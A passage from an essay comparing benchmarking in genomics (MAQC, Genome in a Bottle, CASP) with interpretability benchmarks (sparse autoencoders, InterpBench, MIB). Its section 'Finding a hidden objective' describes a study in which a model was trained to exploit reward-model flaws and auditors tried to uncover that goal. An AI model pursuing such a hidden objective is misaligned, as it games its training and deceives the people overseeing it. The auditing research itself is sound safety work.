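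Tutorials affect beginners most. In *Top Hat deprecation*, sadequr.rahman described following a Galaxy tutorial that called for TopHat and finding that Galaxy's menu now marked the program as deprecated. The user asked whether to carry on with it "until I am more confident about what I am doing". The question is sensible for a novice, but beginners who carry on this way become new users of an obsolete tool. The Minnesota Supercomputing Institute tells its users to substitute HISAT or HISAT2 whenever a Galaxy tutorial uses a TopHat command. This cause is much easier to remove than the others, since it only requires rewriting the tutorial.

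Citation habits are harder to change. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice* (2022) collected accuracy rankings for 498 tools from 68 independent comparisons. Neither a tool's citation count, its journal's prestige, nor its developers' reputation predicted its accuracy. The paper suggests that the first tool for a task gets into a prominent journal because it is new, and that papers on later tools have to compare against it and so cite it. Many scientists say they choose software by its popularity, which ends up favoring the earliest tools.

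### When it makes sense to stay

In the same study, a tool's age did not predict its accuracy either, which gives some support to people who ignore new tools. Accuracy did correlate with continued development, measured by things like the number of contributors and code changes. The correlations were weak, between 0.15 and 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so an active code repository is only weak evidence that a tool is accurate. Still, they favour improving established tools over replacing them. *Another 10 years of PLOS Computational Biology* notes that the journal's most cited genomics papers since 2017 mainly describe upgrades of existing software, such as version 2.5 of BEAST, which reconstructs evolutionary trees.

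Users of an old tool also know its faults. *TopHat really isn't that bad* (2019) defends the program against its critics, and one reader replied that STAR and HISAT could be made more conservative by changing their settings. That is true, but the user has to know which settings to change. A laboratory that stayed on GRCh37 would also have avoided the fault in GRCh38 that hid mutations in U2AF1.

Removing old tools can also make it harder to repeat old work. After DAVID retired its 2010 version, users could no longer pick it by accident, but they also couldn't use the site to rerun the 2014 analysis. Pachter was irritated about TopHat but accepted that people may need old software to reproduce old results. Bioconductor's frozen releases are a reasonable compromise, because the old version remains available while new users get the current one by default. Changing the default is also risky.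 When Minnesota's computing centre upgraded on January 14, 2013, `module load tophat` began to load version 2.0.5 instead of 1.4.1. A script that omitted the version number would have started running a different program that day.

### GPT-2 small and the sentence about Mary and John

Interpretability researchers also habitually use certain models and tasks. One such model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and runs on a laptop. Researchers often study it using indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for this task consisting of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the last ones copy the remaining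 name. A LessWrong user later retested this circuit with a stricter method.

GPT-2 remains popular for much the same reasons that older tools do in genomics. It takes little compute to run, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' survey suggested that many researchers lack the hardware for anything larger. Researchers can also judge a new method more easily on a circuit they already know. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) still uses the GPT-2 family as its example of models that researchers open with TransformerLens.

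Whether this matters depends on how far findings carry over from one model to another. Sawant and Krejčí describe the "universality hypothesis", which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If it were false, they write, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed, since every network would need its own explanation. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object that researchers seldom check whether this holds. When someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, or in a copy trained from another random seed. One exception is a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, who followed circuits through training and across model sizes and found that the general mechanism stayed the same while the particular components changed. A claim about the mechanism,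 such as "the model finds the repeated name and suppresses it", may therefore generalise even though a list of 26 heads will not.

The more worrying habit is using the old circuit as an answer key. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues tested an automatic method for finding circuits partly by whether it recovered circuits that people had found by hand, including this one. That was a natural first test, but if the hand-made circuit lacks a head that matters, a method that finds the head scores lower for it. Similarly, a current enrichment tool would look wrong to someone who trusted the 2010 annotations.

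There is still a good case for keeping the task. Biologists have learned a great deal from many laboratories studying the same organism, the fruit fly. Makelov and colleagues used the task to show that patching can mislead, and they could recognise the misleading result partly because others had already worked out so much about the circuit. The task is useful for testing methods, but results on it are weak evidence about today's much larger models.

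### The rise and reassessment of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) spread much faster than any of the genomics tools. Two groups applied them to small language models in autumn 2023. By mid-2024, researchers were using them on models with billions of parameters, according to Barez and colleagues. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so in August 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia put the features online with labels, so anyone could write a paper about SAE features without training an SAE.

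Evidence that the features were useful came more slowly. At first, researchers mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations and whether people could label the features. Labeling turned out to be a weak test, because SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also produce features that seem meaningful.

AxBench, from January 2025, tested the usefulness of SAEs directly. It used 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and measured how well different methods made Gemma 2 write about each one while following an ordinary instruction. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction, and was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent answer about the right concept scored zero if it ignored the instruction.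 Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and SAEs did worse than several simple methods. SAEs also did worse at detecting concepts in text, where one simple method that did well was to subtract the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. Classifiers built from SAE features did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

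Both tests covered only concepts that the researchers could already name and supply with examples, which suits probes and prompts. SAEs may be more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. AxBench also picked each feature by its label. Arad and colleagues showed later in 2025 that SAEs steer two to three times better if researchers first discard features that have little effect on the model's output. Some of the SAEs' failure on AxBench therefore came from a poor default for choosing features.

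SAEs are still a standard tool in 2026, though more of their faults are now known. Barez and colleagues' survey covers dead features, duplicates, instability across random seeds, and absorption. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because there is a separate feature for "short". A monitor built on the general feature would miss that word without any warning. Sawant and Krejčí's July review introduces SAEs as a way to split tangled activations into "distinct, human-interpretable features". As is normal for a review that maps a field's tools, it deliberately does not appraise the quality of individual studies, but a newcomer who starts there may come away too confident. Google DeepMind had lowered its priority for SAEs, yet it released a larger collection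 of them for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025.

### Did the shared collections help?

On balance, sharing probably sped up the correction. AxBench came out five months after Gemma Scope and depended on its SAEs and their labels. An outside group would have struggled to train comparable SAEs, and critics could have blamed bad results on the group's training. The first major reassessments came within about 18 months of the first papers on SAEs in language models, while DAVID's users waited six years for new annotations.

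The evidence for this is weak because it rests on a few dates, and there is no second interpretability field without shared SAEs to compare. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope itself, so it could have found its negative results without releasing anything. Researchers in younger fields may also change direction more easily because they have fewer finished results to protect.

Sharing may also have caused some delay. The free collections made it easy to study features, but they did not include linear probes or other simple methods for comparison, so researchers had to build those separately. The number of papers that skipped this step is unknown. Counting citations of Gemma Scope, as Wadi and colleagues did for DAVID, would not show which papers tested a simpler method.

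A shared SAE can also make a result look better confirmed than it is, because its features depend partly on the random seed used in training. If ten groups download the same SAE, all ten will find the same feature, and their agreement will look like replication even if the feature would not appear in a new training run. An error in GRCh38 misled laboratories in much the same way, because they all used the same reference genome. A collection with three SAEs for each layer, trained from different seeds, would take about three times as much compute to train, but any user could check whether a feature appears in all three.

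## Reference samples with known answers: MAQC and Genome in a Bottle

A feature that appears in three separately trained SAEs is stable, but it may still be wrong. To measure accuracy, researchers need ground truth, meaning known answers to score a method against. Genomics researchers often start by preparing one large batch of RNA or DNA and sending portions of it to many laboratories. Because the laboratories all have the same material, any disagreement must come from the measurement. If the organisers also know something about its contents, they can work out which laboratories are right.

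### MAQC and the dispute over microarrays

By the early 2000s, researchers had good reasons to distrust microarrays. Tan and colleagues ran identical RNA on three commercial brands of chip, and only four genes showed differences in expression on all three. Two other groups looked for genes specific to stem cells, both using the same brand of chip. Each listed about 200 genes, but only six were on both lists. In 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began the MAQC project with researchers and companies to investigate these discrepancies, as *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies* describes.

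MAQC used two RNA samples. Sample A came from ten cancer cell lines and sample B from the brains of 23 donors. For each of five brands of chip, three laboratories measured each sample five times. Shi, Jones and colleagues (2008), in *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity*, calculated how many genes two lists had in common, using two ways of ranking the genes:

| Comparison | Ranked by size of the difference | Ranked by P-value |
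|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories, same brand | About 90% for most brands, even for lists of 20 genes | 20–40% for lists of up to 100 genes |
| Two brands | 70–85% | Much lower |
| Chips and TaqMan, a separate technique for measuring chosen genes | 80–85% | Much lower, especially for short lists |

The same measurements therefore looked reliable or unreliable depending on how the genes were ranked, and the earlier studies had all ranked them by P-value. The P-values came from a statistic that divides the difference between two samples by an estimate of the noise. With only five measurements per sample, that estimate is noisy too. Suppose both laboratories measure a difference of 2 units for a gene, but the measurements happen to be twice as spread out in one of them. The statistic is then half as large there, and the gene may fall far down that laboratory's list.

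MAQC largely settled the dispute over whether the chips worked, but researchers still disagreed about how to choose genes. Shi and colleagues recommended ranking genes by the size of their change in expression and using a lenient P-value cutoff only to exclude the least certain ones. Some statisticians objected. Agreement between laboratories is a poor goal by itself, since laboratories that listed genes alphabetically would agree perfectly. The match with TaqMan is better evidence because TaqMan is a different technology. Several authors worked for companies that made the chips, which is a reason to value the public data.

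The samples were also easy to tell apart, because cancer cells and brain tissue differ in the expression of thousands of genes. When Shi and colleagues compared two mixtures of A and B, between which no gene differed more than threefold, the laboratories agreed much less under either ranking.

### SEQC: checking answers that nobody knows

SEQC, the project's third phase, applied the same approach to RNA sequencing. *A comprehensive assessment of RNA-seq accuracy, reproducibility and information content* (2014) describes how the SEQC/MAQC-III Consortium sent samples to six sites with Illumina machines and four with Life Technologies machines. Nobody knew the true expression levels of the human genes in samples A or B, so the consortium designed tests that did not require knowing these levels.

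One test used the mixtures. Sample C is three parts A to one part B, and sample D is the reverse. Suppose a gene's expression is 8 in A and 4 in B. Then

C = ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 4 = 7

D = ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 4 = 5

Whatever the true values are, a gene with higher expression in A than in B must decrease in the order A, C, D, B. If a laboratory measures a different order, the measurement is wrong. About 59% of genes were measured in the correct order, and those with large differences between A and B were correct most often.

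Another test compared sample A at one site with sample A at another. The true number of differences is zero, so every gene reported as different is a false positive. Before filtering, all the workflows reported thousands. The consortium then required at least a twofold difference and removed weakly expressed genes. For most comparisons, this cut the false positives to under 1.5% of the number of genes that differed between A and B. After filtering, the sites agreed on up to 95% of the genes that differed.

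The consortium also added 92 synthetic RNAs, called spike-ins, in known amounts. Sequencing measured the ratios between samples well when there was enough of a spike-in, but it measured absolute amounts badly. Some spike-ins consistently came out as much as ten times too high or too low. The total share of reads from spike-ins also varied between batches, even at a single site. But all the sites got nearly the same result when they sequenced a batch that the machine's manufacturer had prepared, so the variation came from preparing the RNA, not from the sequencing machines.

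The MAQC samples are still in use, but *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study* suggests that they are too easy. It tested laboratories on the MAQC samples and the Quartet samples, which come from two parents and their identical twin daughters and differ only subtly. Scores varied more on the Quartet samples, so they better separated good laboratories from weak ones. Many diseases also cause only small changes in expression, so a laboratory that does well at comparing cancer cells with brain tissue could still struggle with patient samples.

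### How Genome in a Bottle builds its answer key

A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the reference genome. Programs called variant callers find variants from sequencing reads, but their results often differ. So Genome in a Bottle, a consortium led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes lists of trusted variants for a few people whose DNA anyone can buy. For the consortium's first genome, *Integrating sequencing datasets to form highly confident SNP and indel genotype calls* (Zook, Chapman and colleagues, 2013) combined 14 datasets from five sequencing technologies, using seven alignment programs and three variant callers.

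Roughly, the consortium builds a list like this:

1. Sequence one person's DNA with several technologies and run several variant callers.
2. At each position, ignore methods that show signs of error there, such as reads that could belong in several places.
3. If the remaining methods agree, accept their answer.
4. If they disagree and nothing shows which is biased, or if all of them may share the same error, mark the region as uncertain.

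The rest of the genome makes up the confident regions. *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* (Wagner, Olson and colleagues, 2022) describes the excluded regions. In some, a person may have two copies of a stretch of DNA that appears only once in the reference, so reads from both copies align to the same place and differences between the copies look like variants. U2AF1 had the opposite problem, because the reference contained an extra copy. Other excluded regions contain repeats as long as the reads.

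Scoring callers only in confident regions makes sense, because errors in the answer key would cause correct calls to be marked wrong. The consortium also checks the key for errors. In one family of two parents and a son, only 0.05% of the variants were inconsistent with the rules of inheritance. Volunteers compared 13 sets of variants with a draft of the 2022 list and examined random samples of the apparent errors. In at least 91% of the sampled cases, the list was right and the caller was wrong.

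The answer key can still be wrong where a new method is right. Researchers scored a new long-read technology against an older version of the list, examined 60 of the technology's apparent false positives, and found that 20 were probably errors in the list. The consortium corrected or removed all 20 in the next version. The circuit for the sentence about Mary and John can be wrong in the same way when used as an answer key, but no consortium maintains it.

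### Precision, recall and the missing hard regions

Two numbers summarise a caller's performance:

precision = true variants reported / all variants reported

recall = true variants reported / all true variants

A caller that reports only the most obvious variants has high precision and low recall. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a genome has 900 true variants in easy regions and 100 in hard ones, and that two callers produce these results:

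| | Caller X: true, false | Precision | Recall | Caller Y: true, false | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy regions | 891, 9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 882, 18 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Hard regions | 50, 30 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 90, 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Whole genome | 941, 39 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 972, 28 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

If the benchmark covers only the easy regions, X scores better than Y and appears to make almost no mistakes. Over the whole genome, Y is better, and X misses about 6% of the variants instead of 1%.

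Something similar happened when Genome in a Bottle expanded its list. Wagner and colleagues scored the same standard set of short-read results against the old and new versions. The number of missed single-letter variants rose from 1,960 to 16,615, or from about 0.06% to 0.5% of the total. Most of the additional misses were in repetitive regions, some of which matter to patients. For example, the old list covered 26% of PMS2, a DNA repair gene, and the new one covers 86%.

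The overall miss rate is still low, but a hospital does not know which regions of a new patient's genome are confident. In *Finding easy regions for short-read variant calling from pangenome data*, Li (2025) notes that benchmarks often report error rates below 0.5%, while two good callers can differ by more than 5% on the same genome. Li estimates that the true whole-genome error rate is closer to 5%, and argues that the choice of confident regions may affect scores more than the choice of caller.

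The answer key for one of the consortium's genomes recently became almost complete. In *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) reconstructed both copies of the genome and found no detectable errors in 99.4% of the sequence. The best variant callers had scored nearly 0.999 on earlier variant lists, which left little apparent room for improvement. But when Hansen and colleagues checked an older reconstruction of the same genome against their own, they found 66,544 errors, fewer than half of them in regions that could be scored with an updated variant list.

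### Models with a known circuit inside

Interpretability researchers rarely know the correct explanation of how an ordinary trained model works. They can score a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, but cannot compare it with the true circuit. One way around this is to build a model that follows a known procedure. Tracr (2023) translates short programs directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. But because these weights don't come from training, they look unlike those of a trained model.

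InterpBench, a later collection, retrains Tracr's models to make them more realistic. The training patches one component's activations and rewards the network if its output changes as the original program's would. It also penalises the network if components outside the intended circuit affect the answer. The resulting weights and activations are close to those of naturally trained models, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026).

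Khan and colleagues used 84 of these models to test whether AI agents can explain circuits. The agent receives a circuit and a few inputs and outputs, and must work out what each component does. One model calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x", so for "x a x x" it outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. In the answer key, one component marks each "x" and another averages the marks. The agent inspects the activations, proposes an explanation and tests it by changing activations, then tries another explanation if the test fails.

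| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components put in the right one of five categories | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose overall task the agent identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores make the agents look better than they are. The most common category accounts for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. Qwen picked the right category two thirds of the time but described components poorly. The descriptions are a better test. Two language models graded them, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade, which matched human grades well on a sample. The stronger models usually started with reasonable hypotheses and failed later, because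 they planned incomplete tests, wrote faulty code or never resolved the question.

Khan and colleagues left out InterpBench's two models of the Mary and John task because agents might remember the published answer. The remaining circuits are small, with two components on average and ten at most, while the published GPT-2 circuit has 26 heads.

### Finding a hidden objective

Auditing exercises hide something in a full language model instead of building a tiny model around a known program. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit invented flaws in reward models, which are systems that grade a language model's answers during training. One invented flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers first trained the model on documents that described the flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them.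 It also exploited flaws that the second stage had not rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Searching the data was also easier than it might be in practice, because the training documents described the flaws explicitly. If a model acquired an objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

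### Five methods and the places where proteins bind

Researchers can sometimes use known biology to check explanations of a model that nobody designed around a known mechanism. Some proteins control genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. A neural network can learn to predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA, and an interpretability method can then score how much each letter contributed to the prediction. If the model has learned the biology and the method works, the highest scores should fall on the motif.

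In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) first used a language model to survey 3,575 papers in this area. They found that 86% used only one interpretability method. Nearly half checked the explanation by eye, and most reported only one to three successful examples. Zhou and colleagues then tested five common methods on three genomic models and five proteins, using experimentally supported motif positions as the known answers.

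The methods often contradicted one another. On a scale where 1 means two methods rank all the letters identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated, the best pair averaged 0.37 and one pair fell slightly below zero. The methods agreed more on the most important letters. The best pair shared about 13 of their top 20 positions, which is respectable, though other pairs shared fewer. Zhou and colleagues describe the best pair as agreeing on fewer than half because their measure, which gave 0.494, divides the shared positions by all the positions that either method chose.

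Results against the answer key depended heavily on the protein. For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, the region that each method scored highest typically overlapped the true motif by more than half. Zhou and colleagues had also chosen MAX as an easy case, but the typical overlap on one of the models was only 20–40%. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero with every method. Readers shown only three good examples from CTCF would not see this variation.

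An interpretability method can score low even when it explains the model correctly. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, so a model could predict binding fairly well by counting those letters and ignoring the motif. A correct explanation of that model would spread importance across the whole sequence and score low against the answer key. When Zhou and colleagues masked the letters that each method ranked highest, the predictions for SP1 and TBP hardly changed. One would expect this if the model relied on many letters at once, but the methods could also have picked the wrong letters. Unlike InterpBench's answer key, which records how the model computes, the motif database records how the protein behaves.

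### Whether success on planted mechanisms carries over

The main objection to planted mechanisms is that a method may find them and still fail on mechanisms that arise through ordinary training. InterpBench's training encourages each component to do one identifiable job and discourages the others from interfering. Ordinarily trained models may spread a job over many components or use one component for several jobs, and InterpBench mostly leaves out these harder cases.

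SEQC's spike-ins support the objection. They were real RNA molecules run through the same machines as human RNA, yet they gave systematically weaker signals on the Illumina machines, possibly because they had shorter tails. If a small physical difference can make synthetic RNA unrepresentative, a circuit trained into a model could easily be unrepresentative too.

Khan and colleagues provide a little evidence on the other side. They tried their agent on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. These results are at least as good as those on the planted circuits. But this is only one circuit, and the answer key was a published human analysis that could be incomplete and that the models might have seen in training.

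I think the objection is right when a method succeeds on a planted circuit, but it is much weaker when a method fails. A method that can't explain a circuit of two components probably can't explain one of 26, so planted circuits are an easy way to reject bad methods. Researchers should still check that the failure wasn't caused by some peculiarity of the artificial model.

SEQC's comparison of sample A with itself avoids much of this problem because it needs no planted mechanism. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by running a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. SAEs have done badly on this test. A paper that reports 500 meaningful features in a trained model could also report how many the same procedure finds in a random one.

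## CASP: blind prediction judged by outsiders

Genome in a Bottle publishes its answers, so developers can adjust a variant caller until it reproduces them. A blind assessment avoids this by collecting submissions before the correct answers are public. The best-known example in biology is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which has tested predictions of protein shapes every two years since 1994.

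Many genes carry the instructions for a protein, a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can do. Laboratories can easily find the order of the amino acids, but measuring the shape is slow and sometimes fails, so researchers spent half a century trying to calculate the shape from the order.

In the early 1990s several groups seemed to be getting close to solving protein structure prediction. According to Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, some of their successes may have been "postdiction", because the predictors already knew the structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that testing a method on published structures risks biasing it towards the known results, even when researchers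 are careful.

### How a round works

Under the rules that CASP (2026) published for its 17th round, the contest runs like this:

1. Laboratories that are about to publish a structure give CASP the amino acid sequence and keep the structure confidential.
2. CASP posts the sequence as a "target", and anyone may submit predicted structures before a deadline.
3. The laboratories hand over the measured structures.
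4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. They may not compete in the categories they judge, and they see group numbers instead of names.
5. Everyone meets to discuss the results. A group that has not described its method in an abstract cannot give a talk and gets no recognition from the assessors.

The laboratories have to delay publication, and in return CASP invites them to co-author papers about the targets. Laboratories supplied 1,300 targets over the first 16 rounds, according to CASP's call for more targets.

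The meeting matters because a ranking alone would not help the losers improve. After the 2018 round, for example, Mohammed AlQuraishi proposed training a single network all the way from sequence to structure. The 2020 winner did this, and Lupas and colleagues consider it an important part of the result.

The organisers choose the categories and change them from round to round. Assessors may add new measures of accuracy, but where possible they also apply the measures from the previous round, so that people can tell whether scores rose because predictions improved or because the measure changed.

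### Scores from 1994 to AlphaFold

Since the third round, the main score for a single protein has been GDT-TS. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If they are 60, 80, 90 and 98, then

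GDT-TS = (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82

Very roughly, a score of 20 is equivalent to a random guess, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

In the first round, predictions were essentially random unless somebody had already measured the structure of a related protein. After the second, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Scores then improved for a few rounds, but Lupas and colleagues report that overall progress largely stopped between the fifth round, in 2002, and the 12th, in 2016. Without a common score and fresh targets every two years, groups could have kept announcing improvements throughout that period.

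The next advance came from comparing related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. Statistical methods from around 2010 made these patterns much clearer, and deep learning later turned them into estimates of the distance between positions. In 2018 the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a newcomer, won that round, although it had the best model for only about a third of the targets.

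In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold2, had a median score of 92.4. CASP also ranks groups by adding up how many standard deviations each of their predictions is above the average entry. AlphaFold2 totalled 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*.

The result was so good that one assessor said the unnamed group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow. Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, tested this with a protein from a microbe's membrane. Their laboratory had collected X-ray data on it but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure. They made the protein a CASP target and, using AlphaFold2's prediction as a starting point, solved the structure readily. Cheating could not explain this prediction, because nobody had known the structure.

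The same target also shows that there can be fewer independent methods than entrants. Of the 20 top-ranked entries, 12 came from one public prediction server, occasionally with small changes.

CASP deserves only part of the credit for AlphaFold2. Lupas and colleagues point out that the network learned from structures that scientists had spent decades and many billions of dollars of public money measuring. CASP gave an outside company a clear problem and made its success hard to dispute.

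### The 2024 plateau and the 2026 round

In 2024, 110 groups from 22 countries submitted over 128,000 models for 101 targets. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' overview, concludes that things "seem to have stalled", but for different reasons in different categories.

Scores for single proteins hardly changed because most are probably already as high as measurement error allows. Predictions of protein complexes (several proteins bound together) can still improve. Leading groups predicted slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

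Predictions of RNA structures were much worse. Almost all were poor unless a related structure was available, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of measured RNA structures to train on. AlphaFold3 beat every participant at predicting the structures of small drug-like molecules attached to proteins, although the organisers had run it only as a control. About half of its predictions were accurate enough to be useful to a chemist.

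CASP changed its categories in response. For 2026 it asked laboratories for antibodies attached to their targets, RNA, very large proteins and other difficult cases. The rule of thumb in its call for targets is that a protein AlphaFold3 can model well is probably too easy. Choosing harder targets keeps the contest useful but makes its scores harder to compare over time. Average accuracy could fall in 2026 even if every method had improved, and AlphaFold3 may look worse than it would on ordinary proteins, because the organisers looked for targets it models poorly.

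Partway through the 2026 season, CASP (2026) counted 269 registered groups, 186 of which had submitted a total of 25,945 models. The season closed in September, and participants met in Rome around the end of November. On November 30 the news agency Xinhua reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes (Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their answers. Xinhua got its information from the supercomputing centre, and its report gives ranks without accuracy scores. The ranks do not show whether the plateau has ended, because a team can come first even when all the predictions are poor.

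### A past winner pays the bills

For years CASP relied on a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The award for fiscal 2024 was $638,990, and the project period ended on May 31, 2025, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. STAT and *Science* reported that Google DeepMind then provided stopgap money.

The contest is cheap by the standards of biology because the laboratories that measure the structures bear the largest cost. Two years of funding at the 2024 rate comes to about $1.3 million, or less than $13,000 for each target in that year's round. But the contest still needs staff and computers, and a single grant had covered much of their cost.

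DeepMind has an interest in how CASP judges AlphaFold, and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold2 team, is on CASP's scientific advisory board, along with leading academic predictors. But a sponsor would find it hard to change a score, because outside laboratories measure the answers, the assessors do not know whose predictions they are judging, and CASP releases the predictions so that anyone can repeat the comparison. The organisers also still criticise methods like AlphaFold, and their 2026 page describes antibody complexes as "a major failure area" for current deep learning methods.

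A sponsor could have more influence over which categories CASP runs and whether there is another round. In 2026 DeepMind broke up its AlphaFold team, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. A company that has finished with a problem has less reason to keep paying for a contest about it. CASP's website still names an NIH institute as its sponsor, so it is unclear how much CASP now depends on DeepMind. Having several smaller sponsors would be safer than relying on either NIH or DeepMind alone.

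### MIB's two tracks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) also uses hidden test data and public rankings. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a particular piece of information.

Both tracks use four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The circuit track also has a small model with a planted circuit. The four main tasks are:

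- the sentence about Mary and John
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the question itself states
- multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level

Interpretability researchers had studied the first two tasks extensively. Mueller and colleagues chose two less-studied tasks as well, so that a method could not do well merely by suiting familiar examples. MIB mostly skips combinations of model and task in which the model cannot do the task. For instance, GPT-2 small answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly, so there is little for a circuit to explain.

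Participants develop methods on public data and then upload their circuits, which a server scores on private prompts. For the Mary and John task, the private prompts contain names and objects that are not in the public ones.

In the second track, participants claim that certain features of a model's activations hold a variable, such as whether to carry the one in an addition. To test this, the server runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces those features with their values from 30 + 47, which needs no carrying. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42, because the one is not carried. The score is the percentage of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

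Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the features from examples of the variable, generally did best among the methods Mueller and colleagues tried. SAE features did no better than the model's raw neurons, which agrees with the disappointing results from AxBench.

### Working out a circuit's score

In the circuit track, the basic measure is faithfulness:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

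Here m is the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the answer to a contrasting prompt. N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it replaced by activations from the contrasting prompt, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced.

Suppose (all the figures are invented) that the gap is 3 in the full model and −2 with everything replaced. A circuit with a gap of 0.5 then has

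f = (0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.5

so it recovers half of the behaviour. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. The score can also exceed 1, because some parts of a model push against the right answer and a circuit may leave them out.

Larger circuits usually score higher, so a single value of f would depend on how large a circuit the researcher chose. MIB therefore asks for circuits of several sizes and plots f against size. It takes two scores from the curve:

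- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it rewards circuits that perform the task well.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and it rewards circuits that behave like the full model.

With four sizes instead of MIB's ten, two methods might compare like this:

| Share of the model's connections kept | Method A: gap | Method A: f | Method B: gap | Method B: f |
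|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.0 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.0 |

If straight lines join the points, the areas for method A are

CPR = 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.825

CMD = 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.175

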